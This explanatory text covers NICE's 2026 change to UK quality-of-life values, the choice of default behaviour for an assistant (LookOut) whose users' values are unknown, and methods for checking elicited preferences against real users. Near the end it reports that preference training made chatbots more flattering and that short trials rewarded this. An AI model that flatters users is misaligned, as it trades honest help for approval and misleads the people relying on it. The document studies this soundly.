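Every cancer treatment looked better than before, and every treatment in the last row looked worse. That row included medicines for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and hair loss.

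This is because the new values are mostly higher and closer together. To use invented figures, suppose a treatment moves a patient from a state valued at 0.50 to one valued at 0.70 on the old scale, and the same two states are valued at 0.65 and 0.78 on the new one. Over ten years, the improvement is worth 1.3 QALYs instead of 2, or 35% less. An extra year of life in the better state is worth 0.78 QALYs instead of 0.70, or 11% more.

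Part of the spread in the old values came from a single term in the 1990s model. It subtracted a further 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem in at least one dimension, which was 211 of the 243 states. A treatment that relieved a patient's only extreme problem recovered the whole 0.269 on top of the gain in that dimension, so some improvements in quality of life looked especially large.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Biz and colleagues point out that their cases may not represent all of NICE's work, but that the pattern follows from the two value sets. The 61.4% figure comes from only 11 decisions, and most of those treatments had gained very few QALYs to begin with, so a small change in price could greatly alter the cost per QALY.

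### NICE's decision

NICE proposed the change in April 2026 and confirmed it in an interim methods statement on 27 August. Cheng and colleagues report that, from that date, the standard analysis for adults must use the five-level questionnaire and the new UK values. The statement replaces the earlier instruction to convert answers to the 1990s values and takes precedence over NICE's existing manuals. In its April proposal, NICE said it would not reopen past recommendations just because the values had changed.

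NICE accepted that the change could disadvantage some groups, including people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis. It decided that this did not justify keeping values it considered less accurate, and planned to brief its committees on which groups might be disadvantaged. Based on confidential price data, it did not expect a significant effect on patients' access to treatments that improve quality of life without extending life.

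The drug industry is less confident. In Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry reports that its check of 71 appraisals found a risk that patients would lose access to some medicines or have it restricted. The association's members sell these medicines, so they have a financial interest in the answer, but outsiders also can't check the confidential prices NICE uses. The first appraisals under the new rules will be better evidence than either forecast.

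### Whose values should count

NICE requires values from a representative sample of the public, most of whom have never experienced the health states they are valuing. This is the usual practice, although Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, notes that some value sets use patients' preferences instead. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines has preferred values from people who have the condition.

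It matters whose values are used because patients often value their own state more highly than other people do. David Sackett and George Torrance found this in 1978 for people on kidney dialysis. Suppose the public gives a state a value of 0.4 and patients living in it give it 0.6. With the public's values, a cure gains 0.6 QALYs a year and prolonging life in the state gains 0.4. With the patients' values, the figures swap. Using patients' values would therefore make cures look less worthwhile and life-extending treatments more so.

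The best argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the state is like. Participants in a time trade-off read five short statements, such as having severe problems washing or dressing, and imagine living that way for ten years. They can easily picture what they would lose, but not the new routines, equipment and interests that would make the state easier to bear. If QALYs are meant to measure how well people's lives are going, it seems perverse to prefer a stranger's guess to the report of someone living that life.

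Defenders of the public's values reply that the NHS works like insurance, because taxpayers pay for it before they know which illnesses they will have. The values help determine how a shared budget is divided between those illnesses, and patients with one condition have a stake in that division. Their higher values may also reflect lowered expectations. Someone who no longer minds being unable to leave the house has still lost something, but if their health were valued close to 1, the NHS would have little reason to restore what they lost.

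Relying on patients would also be difficult because it would be hard to find enough people in the worst states, and many of them would be too ill for a long interview. Of the 7,169 people whose answers Cheng and colleagues analysed, only 24 had severe or extreme problems in all five dimensions.

Much of the dispute is about what happens when patients adapt. If a patient has found new work and new pleasures, the patient's higher value reflects a real improvement that the public failed to foresee. But the public's lower value may be a better guide to what treatment could achieve if the patient has only stopped hoping for more. A single number for the state can't distinguish the two. Researchers could tell participants how patients' lives typically change before asking for values, which would correct some of the public's ignorance while leaving the decision with the people who pay.

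Even then, the answers would depend on whose life the question is about. OHE points out that time trade-offs ask participants about their own lives. The new values are based on these answers and tend to favour treatments that extend life. When researchers instead ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many participants put better quality of life ahead of longer survival.

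## Deciding for a user whose own values are unknown

NICE can apply one table of values to every adult patient because it divides a shared budget. An assistant like LookOut acts for one person at a time, and a new user's values may be far from average. The designer can use the average anyway, have the system ask the user first, guard against the worst mistake, or assume the user is cautious.

### One decision, four responses

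Suppose a new LookOut user is equally likely to resemble user 1 from the earlier example, who has g = 4 and l = 1, or user 2, who has g = 1 and l = 4. Both sets of numbers are on a common scale. For a message with p = 0.6, opening the calendar instead of doing nothing is worth

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 to user 1

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 to user 2

The average is 0.5, so LookOut should open the calendar if it goes by average utility.

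If LookOut knew which kind of user it had, it would open the calendar for user 1 and leave it closed for user 2, for an average utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. That is 0.5 more than it can expect without knowing, so LookOut should ask if the question would bother the user by less than 0.5.

A designer can also try to limit regret, the utility a user loses when the system doesn't do what is best by that user's own values. If LookOut opens the calendar, user 2 has one unit of regret. If it leaves the calendar closed, user 1 has two. Under the minimax regret rule, the system picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so LookOut opens the calendar. If the designer instead assumes that every new user is cautious, like user 2, LookOut leaves it closed.

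| Response | Calendar | Average value | Regret for user 1 | Regret for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the average | Open | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask first, at a cost of c | Depends on the answer | 1 − c | c | c |
| Minimax regret | Open | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Assume a cautious user | Closed | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Minimax regret and the average lead to the same choice here, but they would not if fewer than a third of users were like user 1. If nine in ten users were like user 2, opening the calendar would be worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 on average, so leaving it closed would be better on average. Opening it would still minimise the maximum regret, which does not depend on how common each kind of user is.

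LookOut could instead ask whether the user wants the calendar for this message. That answer is worth 1.0, twice as much as learning the user's values, but it doesn't help with the next message. Knowing the user's values is worth another 0.5 each time a similar message arrives.

A designer who stores only the average misses this benefit. Opening the calendar is still worth 0.5 for a single average user with g = l = 2.5, but the system has nothing left to learn about the user's values, so asking looks pointless. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result about assistants that can defer to a person. If the person chooses perfectly, the assistant always does best by leaving the decision to them. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about their utilities. A system should therefore store how much users'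 values vary as well as their mean.

### Starting from the population and asking

A designer who has records of earlier users' values can use them to decide which questions to ask a new user. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) developed a method for this and tried it on decisions about prenatal testing.

A pregnant woman can have chorionic villus sampling or amniocentesis to test for conditions such as Down's syndrome, or she can have neither. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling carries a higher risk, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. After the result, she decides whether to continue the pregnancy. The best plan depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors had often applied one "universal" utility function to everyone,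 which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues object that such advice rarely suits all women.

Their method has five steps:

1. Start with the distribution of utilities among earlier patients.
2. Find the plan that is best for the mean of that distribution.
3. Estimate the new patient's expected loss under this plan. To do this, draw many possible sets of utilities from the distribution, find the best plan for each, and average the shortfalls. If the result is below a preset limit, recommend the plan and stop.
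4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
5. Rule out the utilities that conflict with the answer and return to step 2.

Each question is a single comparison from a standard gamble. After one answer, the method usually moves on to a different outcome instead of adjusting the probability until the respondent can't decide.

Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most informative probability to ask about is always one at which two plans are equally good. The 100 invented users from the earlier section, whose thresholds were 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80, illustrate why. For a message with p = 0.6, the right choice depends only on whether the new user's threshold is above or below 0.6. Asking "If 60 of 100 such messages called for the calendar, should LookOut open it for all of them?" settles this and is worth 0.37. The same question with 30 messages instead of 60 only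 separates the 35 users whose threshold is 0.20 from everyone else, so it is worth 0.27.

The researchers had the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women, tested the method on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. With the looser of two stopping limits, the method needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With the stricter limit it needed 5.9 to 9.0, and it never needed more than 16. The model had 108 outcomes, of which more than 70 could realistically occur. Asking about each of those just once would take around 70 questions per woman, and an ordinary standard gamble takes several questions per outcome. The questions were also fairly easy, because the probability in the first one was typically 0.41 away from the probability at which the woman would have been undecided.

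On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser limit and 0.001 to 0.015 with the stricter one. The worst losses were 0.28 and 0.087, respectively. The method stops when the *expected* loss is small, so it can stop too early for a woman whose values are rare. The sample was small, and the researchers had to assume that a woman's utilities for different outcomes were unrelated and didn't depend on her age. They took the answers from utilities the women had already given, so they didn't test how well the method works for tired or confused patients.

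Mistaken answers make questions less valuable. In the example with two kinds of user, asking about the user's values is worth 0.35 instead of 0.5 if one answer in ten is wrong. Chajewska and colleagues don't subtract the burden of answering from a question's value, although they note that doing so would be easy.

### Limiting the worst mistake

Designers often have no records of earlier users' values. They may still know roughly how large g and l can be, and minimax regret needs nothing more. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define it in three stages. The regret of choosing x instead of y is the largest value of

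u(y) − u(x)

for any utility function u that fits what the system knows. The maximum regret of x is its largest regret compared with any available y. The system then chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. If that figure is still too high, it asks whether one of the utilities is above a certain value, narrows the range accordingly, and calculates again.

Suppose g and l are known only to be between 1 and 4, and LookOut's designer will accept a regret of up to 0.25. At p = 0.6, opening the calendar is worth 0.6g − 0.4l, which ranges from −1 to 2. The maximum regret is 1 for opening it and 2 for leaving it closed, so opening is the better choice but still exceeds the designer's limit. LookOut asks whether g is above 2.5. If the user says yes, opening the calendar is worth at least 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.1, so LookOut can open it with a regret of at most 0.1. If the user says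 no, and then says that l is above 2.5, the value is between −1 and 0.5. Leaving the calendar closed is now the better choice, but its regret could be as high as 0.5, so LookOut needs to ask more questions.

Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next question, using simulated users who were renting cars or looking for property. In one method, each question halves the range of possible values for the most uncertain utility. This guarantees steady progress, but many of the questions concern options that nobody would choose. A second method limits questions to the current recommendation and the alternative that could beat it by the most. It has a weaker guarantee but worked much better in the simulations.

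Critics consider minimax regret too cautious because it is based on the least favourable user, however unlikely that user is. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a few questions usually reduce the maximum regret to a very low level. They add that it is hard to assign a sensible probability to every possible utility function, and that a good average result does little for a user who gets a bad one. Some companies that used such software for purchasing wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might waste. The guarantee holds only if the user's real utilities are within the initial ranges and the user's answers are consistent, and real users often give inconsistent answers.

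Adding a third option can also change how minimax regret ranks the first two. Suppose LookOut could hide all messages from the sender for a week, which would be worth −3 to user 1 and 1.5 to user 2. Opening the calendar would then have a maximum regret of 2.5, because user 2 could have had 1.5 instead of −1. The maximum regret would be 2 for doing nothing and 5 for hiding the messages. LookOut would therefore switch from opening the calendar to doing nothing because of an option it doesn't choose.

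Preference-robust optimisation is even more cautious. It assumes the least favourable utility function for each option and picks the option that does best on that assumption. In the two-user example, opening the calendar could be worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so LookOut does nothing. It would do the same if 99 users in 100 were like user 1, even though opening the calendar would then be worth 1.97 on average. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, accept that such decisions can be too conservative when many utility functions remain possible.

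Chen and colleagues address this by narrowing the possibilities quickly, and they apply their method to software that gives investment advice. Suppose an investor's utility is 0 for gaining nothing and 1 for gaining £10,000, and the answers so far allow anything from 0.3 to 0.8 for gaining £3,000. If no other amount has a wider range, the software asks whether the investor would prefer £3,000 for certain or a 55% chance of £10,000. Either answer cuts the range in half. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this eventually reveals the true utility function, and in their numerical tests it narrows the possibilities much faster than three earlier methods. They also warn that too many questions can make the answers worse. Since the method always targets the widest range, it may ask some questions about amounts that don't affect the investment decision.

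### Buchak's argument for caution

Some philosophers defend a cautious default on moral grounds. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, unless a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

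Buchak's theory of rational choice differs from expected utility theory by adding a risk function, r, which determines how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If doing nothing is worth 0 whether or not the user wants the calendar, then opening it is worth

−l + r(p) × (g + l)

With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². For a user with g = l = 2.5, opening the calendar at p = 0.6 is then worth −2.5 + 0.36 × 5 = −0.7 instead of 0.5. The probability above which opening it is worthwhile rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Buchak regards both attitudes as rational.

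The argument for caution has four premises:

1. Reasonable people can weigh the same risk differently, even if they agree on the probabilities and on how good each outcome is.
2. If you know how someone weighs risks, you should choose for them as they would choose for themselves.
3. If you don't know, you may choose an option for them only if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky.
4. Nobody can fault you for being too careful on their behalf, as long as you stay within reason.

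Buchak concludes that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-avoidant one within reason. "Within reason" rules out extremes, such as the attitude of someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident. The default applies even if most people would take the risk, so long as a sizeable minority would refuse.

This argument covers attitudes to risk but not tastes. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether they prefer chocolate or vanilla, Buchak thinks there is no default, and you could reasonably go by what most people like. In LookOut, a user's threshold of 0.8 has at least two explanations. The user may consider an unwanted window four times as bad as welcome help is good, or may consider them equally important but give an 80% chance of welcome help a weight of only one half. Buchak's principle supports a cautious default only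 in the second case. Users 1 and 2 differ in their utilities, so a designer who treats every newcomer as user 2 extends the principle beyond what Buchak defends.

### Objections to the cautious default

The fourth premise has attracted the most criticism. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) points out that Buchak doesn't explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. In later work, Buchak compares the choice to dividing benefits among a person's possible future selves, with more concern for the worst off. Thoma replies that this would also justify caution when we know the person is happy to take risks, which conflicts with the second premise. Buchak (2026) returned to the comparison in a conference talk that set out a single framework for known and unknown attitudes.

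Caution may also be wrong when every safe option is bad. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that we may sometimes take a gamble for someone even if its expected utility is lower. Suppose a charity can give a destitute family either enough to make them slightly less poor or a small chance of escaping poverty altogether. On Hecht's view, the charity could justify the gamble to the family even if it failed, because the safe option would have left them without a decent life. By contrast, the philosopher Julian Jonker concludes that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason to be careful with them.

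Buchak appeals to how we ordinarily choose for others, but the evidence for such a habit is mixed. Thoma cites Polman and Wu's 2020 review of experiments, in which people were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less. Their choices for others also had little to do with what they thought those people would choose. This makes the appeal to common practice less convincing, though it doesn't refute a moral principle, since people may be choosing badly.

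Thoma argues that we first have to settle what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a patient would rather lose two years of life for certain than take a 10% chance of losing 18. The doctor chooses the gamble anyway, and the patient loses no years. If the patient's caution was only a strategy for living longer, the doctor achieved that goal in another reasonable way. But if the patient also valued avoiding the gamble itself, the doctor took away something the patient cared about, even though the gamble turned out well. Arguments for respecting people's values therefore apply much more clearly when an attitude to risk is itself one of those values. Thoma notes that both kinds of attitude may play a part in how people choose.

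### How cautious an AI agent should be

AI agents that book flights or invest money have to take risks for their users. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish two roles for these agents. A proxy represents its user, as a personal assistant does when sending emails in someone's name, and should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developer can decide how much risk it takes or offer a few versions, as pension providers do with conservative, moderate and aggressive funds.

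Clatterbuck and colleagues consider whether developers should follow Buchak's principle when they don't know what a user would want. In Buchak's example, a driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the seatbelts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this reasoning counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain. A client whose financial planner is too timid ends up with less money and can fairly complain. Treating losses as more important than missed gains already assumes an aversion to risk, so it can't justify that aversion.

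Caution about each small decision can also be costly over many decisions. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would agree to 100 of them. Each toss gains $125 on average, so refusing all 100 gives up an average of $12,500. The chance of losing money also falls from 50% on one toss to about 7% over 100. An agent that makes hundreds of small choices for someone should therefore consider them together.

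The average user, however, isn't indifferent to risk. In Holt and Laury's 2002 experiments, which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, between 56% and 81% of participants were averse to risk, depending on the stakes and conditions. An agent that copied the typical attitude would be moderately careful, but less careful than one that copied the most careful reasonable person.

Fitting an agent's attitude to risk to each user may be difficult. In a summary of their report, Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's descriptions of their general attitude to risk, and their track records, are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. Because this information is fairly coarse, they suggest that matching users to a few preset risk levels may work better than training a model on each person's preferences. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne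 Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) finds that agents behave differently when running out of resources would end their task. An agent may therefore take different risks than its user would, even if its utilities are right.

### Is an average default fair?

An average default has three advantages. It is predictable, because two colleagues who receive the same message see LookOut do the same thing, and either can explain it to the other. It treats people equally in the sense that nobody gets different help because the software guessed their tastes from their age or job. It also requires little personal data, whereas Horvitz and Apacible had to film people at work to learn when interruptions bothered them.

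The main objection is that the same people lose every time. Bad luck tends to even out over many messages, but the losses from a default that doesn't fit the user add up. The table shows the average loss per 1,000 messages for users 1 and 2, assuming that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and LookOut can't ask.

| Default threshold | Loss for user 1 | Loss for user 2 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
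| 0.2 (right for user 1) | 0 | 900 | 450 |
| 0.5 (average) | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| 0.8 (right for user 2) | 900 | 0 | 450 |

If the two kinds of user are equally common, the cautious default of 0.8 causes twice the mean loss of the average default, and all of it falls on users like user 1. The average default does well here partly because the two users are equally far from it. If 95% of users were like user 1, the average threshold would be 0.23. Most people would then lose almost nothing, but the few like user 2 would lose about 810 units per 1,000 messages. The same rule would apply to everyone, but it would serve those few less well.

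An override, such as LookOut's option to enter one's own utilities or thresholds, can help these users without changing the default for others. It only works for people who find the setting and can express their annoyance as a number. Presets with plain descriptions would make that number easier to choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that users who choose a level of risk share responsibility for it, although developers may still have to exclude reckless options, such as a financial agent that spends all of someone's savings on lottery tickets.

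Users are also more likely to correct some defaults than others. User 2 sees every unwanted window and has a reason to look for the settings. With a cautious default, user 1 may never realise that LookOut could have helped, so the mistake can last for years. A short question during the first week would reach both users. If the question bothers each user by 5 units and reveals the right threshold, the gain over a threshold of 0.5 makes up for the bother after 23 messages.

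## Checking the values against real users

LookOut's developers can test its probabilities against what users turn out to want, but they can't test the utility of 0.2 that the example table gives to an unwanted window, because no event or instrument reading corresponds to it. A sensor could record a user's pulse after an interruption, but someone would still have to decide how many extra heartbeats a missed appointment is worth. A utility only summarises how a person chooses between uncertain options, and even then some of its features are arbitrary. Designers can therefore check it only by comparing one set of choices or answers with another.

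| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices kept back from the fitting | A formula that doesn't match how the person answers | A bias that affects every question in the same way |
| Repeat a question later | Answers that depend on mood or chance | A misunderstanding that lasts |
| Ask in two different ways | Answers that depend on the form of the question | Which of the two answers is right |
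| Compare answers with behaviour | Values that people state but don't act on | Whether the behaviour was a habit or a preference |
| Measure regret in use | Decisions that leave users worse off | Whether the values, the probabilities or the interface caused the loss |

### Forty questions about donor hearts

The first test estimates a person's utilities from some of their choices and uses them to predict the rest, called held-out choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the rules for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Earlier surveys had often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. This survey asked which results they wanted from the whole system, and left software to find an allocation policy that achieves them.

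Each question showed two sets of results on six objectives: years of life gained per heart, one-year survival among patients still waiting, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups (patients in poor areas and patients who are biologically hard to match), and the distance each heart travels. Participants chose option A, option B or "too close to call".

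The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six objectives, each scaled from 0 to 1, with weights that add up to 1. Every answer then rules out some weights. To take a case with only two objectives, suppose option A scores 0.8 on life years and 0.2 on short distances, while option B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on life years, A is better when

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w)

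which means that w is above 0.7. Someone who picks A has ruled out every lower value.

In its first phase, the algorithm asks up to 30 questions, each designed to split the remaining possible weights through the middle. This narrows them quickly at first but can stall. The second phase starts with millions of hypothetical sets of results, scaled so that a person's favourite set has the same proportions as their weights. The algorithm draws a random sample, asks the person to rank it by comparing two sets at a time, and discards every set that can't be the favourite given the answers. It repeats this until few remain. For someone who answers consistently, the final estimate is within 0.05 of the true weights, measured as the distance between the two lists after scaling both to length one.

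Twenty-six people finished. They answered 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74), then ten more random questions for validation. Their fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the validation answers, or 80.0% when the twelve "too close to call" answers are excluded. Those twelve count as errors unless the two fitted utilities are exactly equal. Because the sample is small, the average accuracy for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 82% with those answers included.

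Most of the errors were on close calls. If we also count answers as correct when the model favours the wrong option by no more than 0.1, its accuracy rises to 91.2%.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could do better than the weighted sum, which can't express thresholds or principles that people may have. The test used 130 validation questions from thirteen participants who had explained some of their earlier choices in words. The weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time. Three language models that read the earlier answers and explanations scored between 64.6% and 73.1%. When language models also saw the fitted weights, the best score was 79.2%, four answers short of the weighted sum. This is fair evidence that the weighted sum loses little, but two of the three models were small, and a stronger one might learn more from the explanations.

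The validation questions tested each person's own weights, but the allocation policy uses the mean of all 26 people's weights. One person's weights can differ a lot from the mean. For example, the mean weight on transplants for patients who are hard to match was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. To test the mean weights, the researchers could use the mean of the other 25 people's weights to predict each person's ten answers.

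### High accuracy without any effect on behaviour

Held-out questions usually have the same format as the questions used for fitting, so a utility function can predict the answers well without capturing anything that matters elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives an example in which the users are language models. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

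The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could produce better work, since entries written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Entries won only 40.5% of the time when the prize would fund something harmful.

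The models may not have treated the promised funding as real, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' preferences did match the donation advice they gave. The result also doesn't show that people's answers are equally detached from what they do. It does show that 94% accuracy is possible with no detectable effect on behaviour, so the 75.8% for hearts isn't necessarily weaker evidence about what someone values. Zhang and colleagues' 75% agreement between annotators and their attention formula has the same limit, because it also covers only one kind of judgement.

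### The people who left

Of the 48 people who started the heart survey, 22 (46%) quit after an average of 8.3 questions. The researchers removed them from the study.

Dropout biases a survey's results if the people who leave have different values from those who stay; otherwise it only makes the sample smaller. People who hate being questioned are likely to abandon a long questionnaire, and they may also be the people who most dislike an assistant's questions. Suppose 26 LookOut users finish a survey and have a threshold of 0.5, while 22 who leave have a threshold of 0.8, and both groups care equally strongly overall. The shared threshold for all 48 is 0.64, but the survey gives 0.50. The survey's held-out accuracy could still be perfect, because every held-out answer comes from someone who stayed.

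Without assumptions about the 22 leavers, we can only calculate limits on the mean weight for everyone. The finishers gave life years a mean weight of 0.37. If every leaver would have given a weight of 0, the overall mean would be 0.20, and if every leaver would have given 1, it would be 0.66. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't rule them out from the finishers' data alone. The leavers' early answers could narrow the range, since eight comparisons already exclude many weights.

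The finishers weren't typical of the public either. The researchers recruited through academic communities, 14 of the 26 finishers had doctorates, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. Their average describes only that group. A claim about patients or donors would need a sample of patients or donors, and a survey short enough for most of them to finish.

### Asking the same question again

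A fitted table is of little use if the person would give different answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. In one hard case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative, while patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and supported nobody.

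The analysis included 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second, because the rest had answered too few questions. On easy pairs, people made the same choice more than 99% of the time. On hard pairs, they departed from their usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time, according to the paper's summary. For the three hard pairs in the second study, the rate was between 12% and 14%. Five of the 52 people in that study never changed an answer.

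These figures understate how often two single surveys would disagree. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Even a perfect model of this person could predict their next answer no more than 86% of the time. Some of the errors in the heart study may therefore reflect people's own inconsistency. We can't tell how many, because its validation questions didn't repeat earlier ones.

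Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and their answers were least stable when their fitted priorities for the two patients were close. This is a problem for surveys designed to ask few questions, because close choices reveal the most about a person's exchange rates. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the benefit of choosing questions adaptively depends on how variable the answers are.

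Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person from different days agreed on 79.6% of possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from estimating each model from 60 choices, since the same procedure gave 88.6% agreement when applied to a perfectly consistent rule.

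A larger follow-up mostly confirmed the finding. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, out of 1,410 who had started. These participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average. Models fitted to each person made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable people than for the most stable, and the errors tended to increase over time.

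Keswani and colleagues found that some participants based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been tired, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Repeating the questions can't show which explanation is right, because the choices would look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

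General statements seem to last longer than particular choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had described two years earlier how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Shown their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% made changes when given the chance. Approving your own earlier words is an easier test than making the same choice again.

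### Other answers, behaviour and regret

The same experiment compared several measures of preference. Participants talked to four chatbots without knowing how they differed, then rated them, ranked them and named the most they would pay for each. A participant's highest-rated chatbot was also first in their ranking 68.8% of the time, and it was the one they would pay the most for 72.3% of the time. Averaged across participants, however, every measure put the four chatbots in the same order. The choice of measure therefore matters less for a table of values meant for the average user than for one fitted to an individual.

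Participants' answers agreed much less with their behaviour. The chatbot they talked to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases, not far above the 25% expected by chance. People may write more to a chatbot because its first reply was poor, so the mismatch doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter's feed with users' stated wishes had the advantage that users could accept or reject each tweet in the feed.

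Regret in use is closest to what a designer cares about, but its definition depends on the utilities being checked. A practical substitute is to let people try two versions. LookOut could open the calendar at a threshold of 0.5 for one fortnight and 0.8 for another, in random order, and then ask the user which setting to keep. This would detect bad probabilities and a clumsy interface as well as bad values, but it wouldn't show which of them caused the problem. It would also miss help that the user never knew was possible.

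Kirk and colleagues' experiment similarly compared a chatbot trained on everyone's pooled preferences with one that also learned from each participant's own. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the standard model and the personalized version only 1.46 points above the pooled one, so these users lost little by getting a chatbot fitted to the average.

However, each set of conversations could be as short as two minutes. Training on preferences had also made the chatbots more flattering, which participants rewarded. Someone who enjoys flattery in a short conversation may regret relying on it over a year, and only a longer trial could detect that regret.

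### Language models in place of people

Because such trials are slow and expensive, many developers test their systems on language models that simulate users. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each participant's profile and had it repeat the experiment. On average, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots almost exactly as people did, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between the two sets of scores. Each correlation is based on only four chatbots, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

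The simulation was much worse at representing individuals. It identified a participant's favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time when it read their real conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own. Participants' own ratings and rankings had agreed 68.8% of the time. The order of the list also affected the simulated users' rankings. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first chatbot listed best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time, although the order was random.

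They also differed too little from one another, a problem other researchers have also found. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a number-choosing game in which GPT-4 reproduced people's most popular answers but gave the less common ones far too rarely. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that typical simulations get the direction of effects right but misjudge their size or make people too alike. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews comparisons of language models with people. In one of these, a study with 3,200 people, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that language models can misrepresent identity groups and understate the differences within them.

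Variation among simulated users matters even to a designer who wants only an average. If simulated users are all alike, asking a user about their values looks worthless, just as it does when a system stores only the mean. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) supports using simulations to explore group patterns but not to replace experiments on people, partly because different models give different results.

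Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 tasks. On a scale where 100 means the simulator matches people perfectly, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were more cooperative, showed less frustration and rated the service more highly than people did, and the customer-service agent succeeded more often with them. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers.

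The gap between simulated and real users may be narrowing for some kinds of behaviour. *OdysSim* (2026) introduces a small model built to simulate people. On a similar test, the model scored 93.2 for how customers react to the agent, nearly the same as the score for real users.

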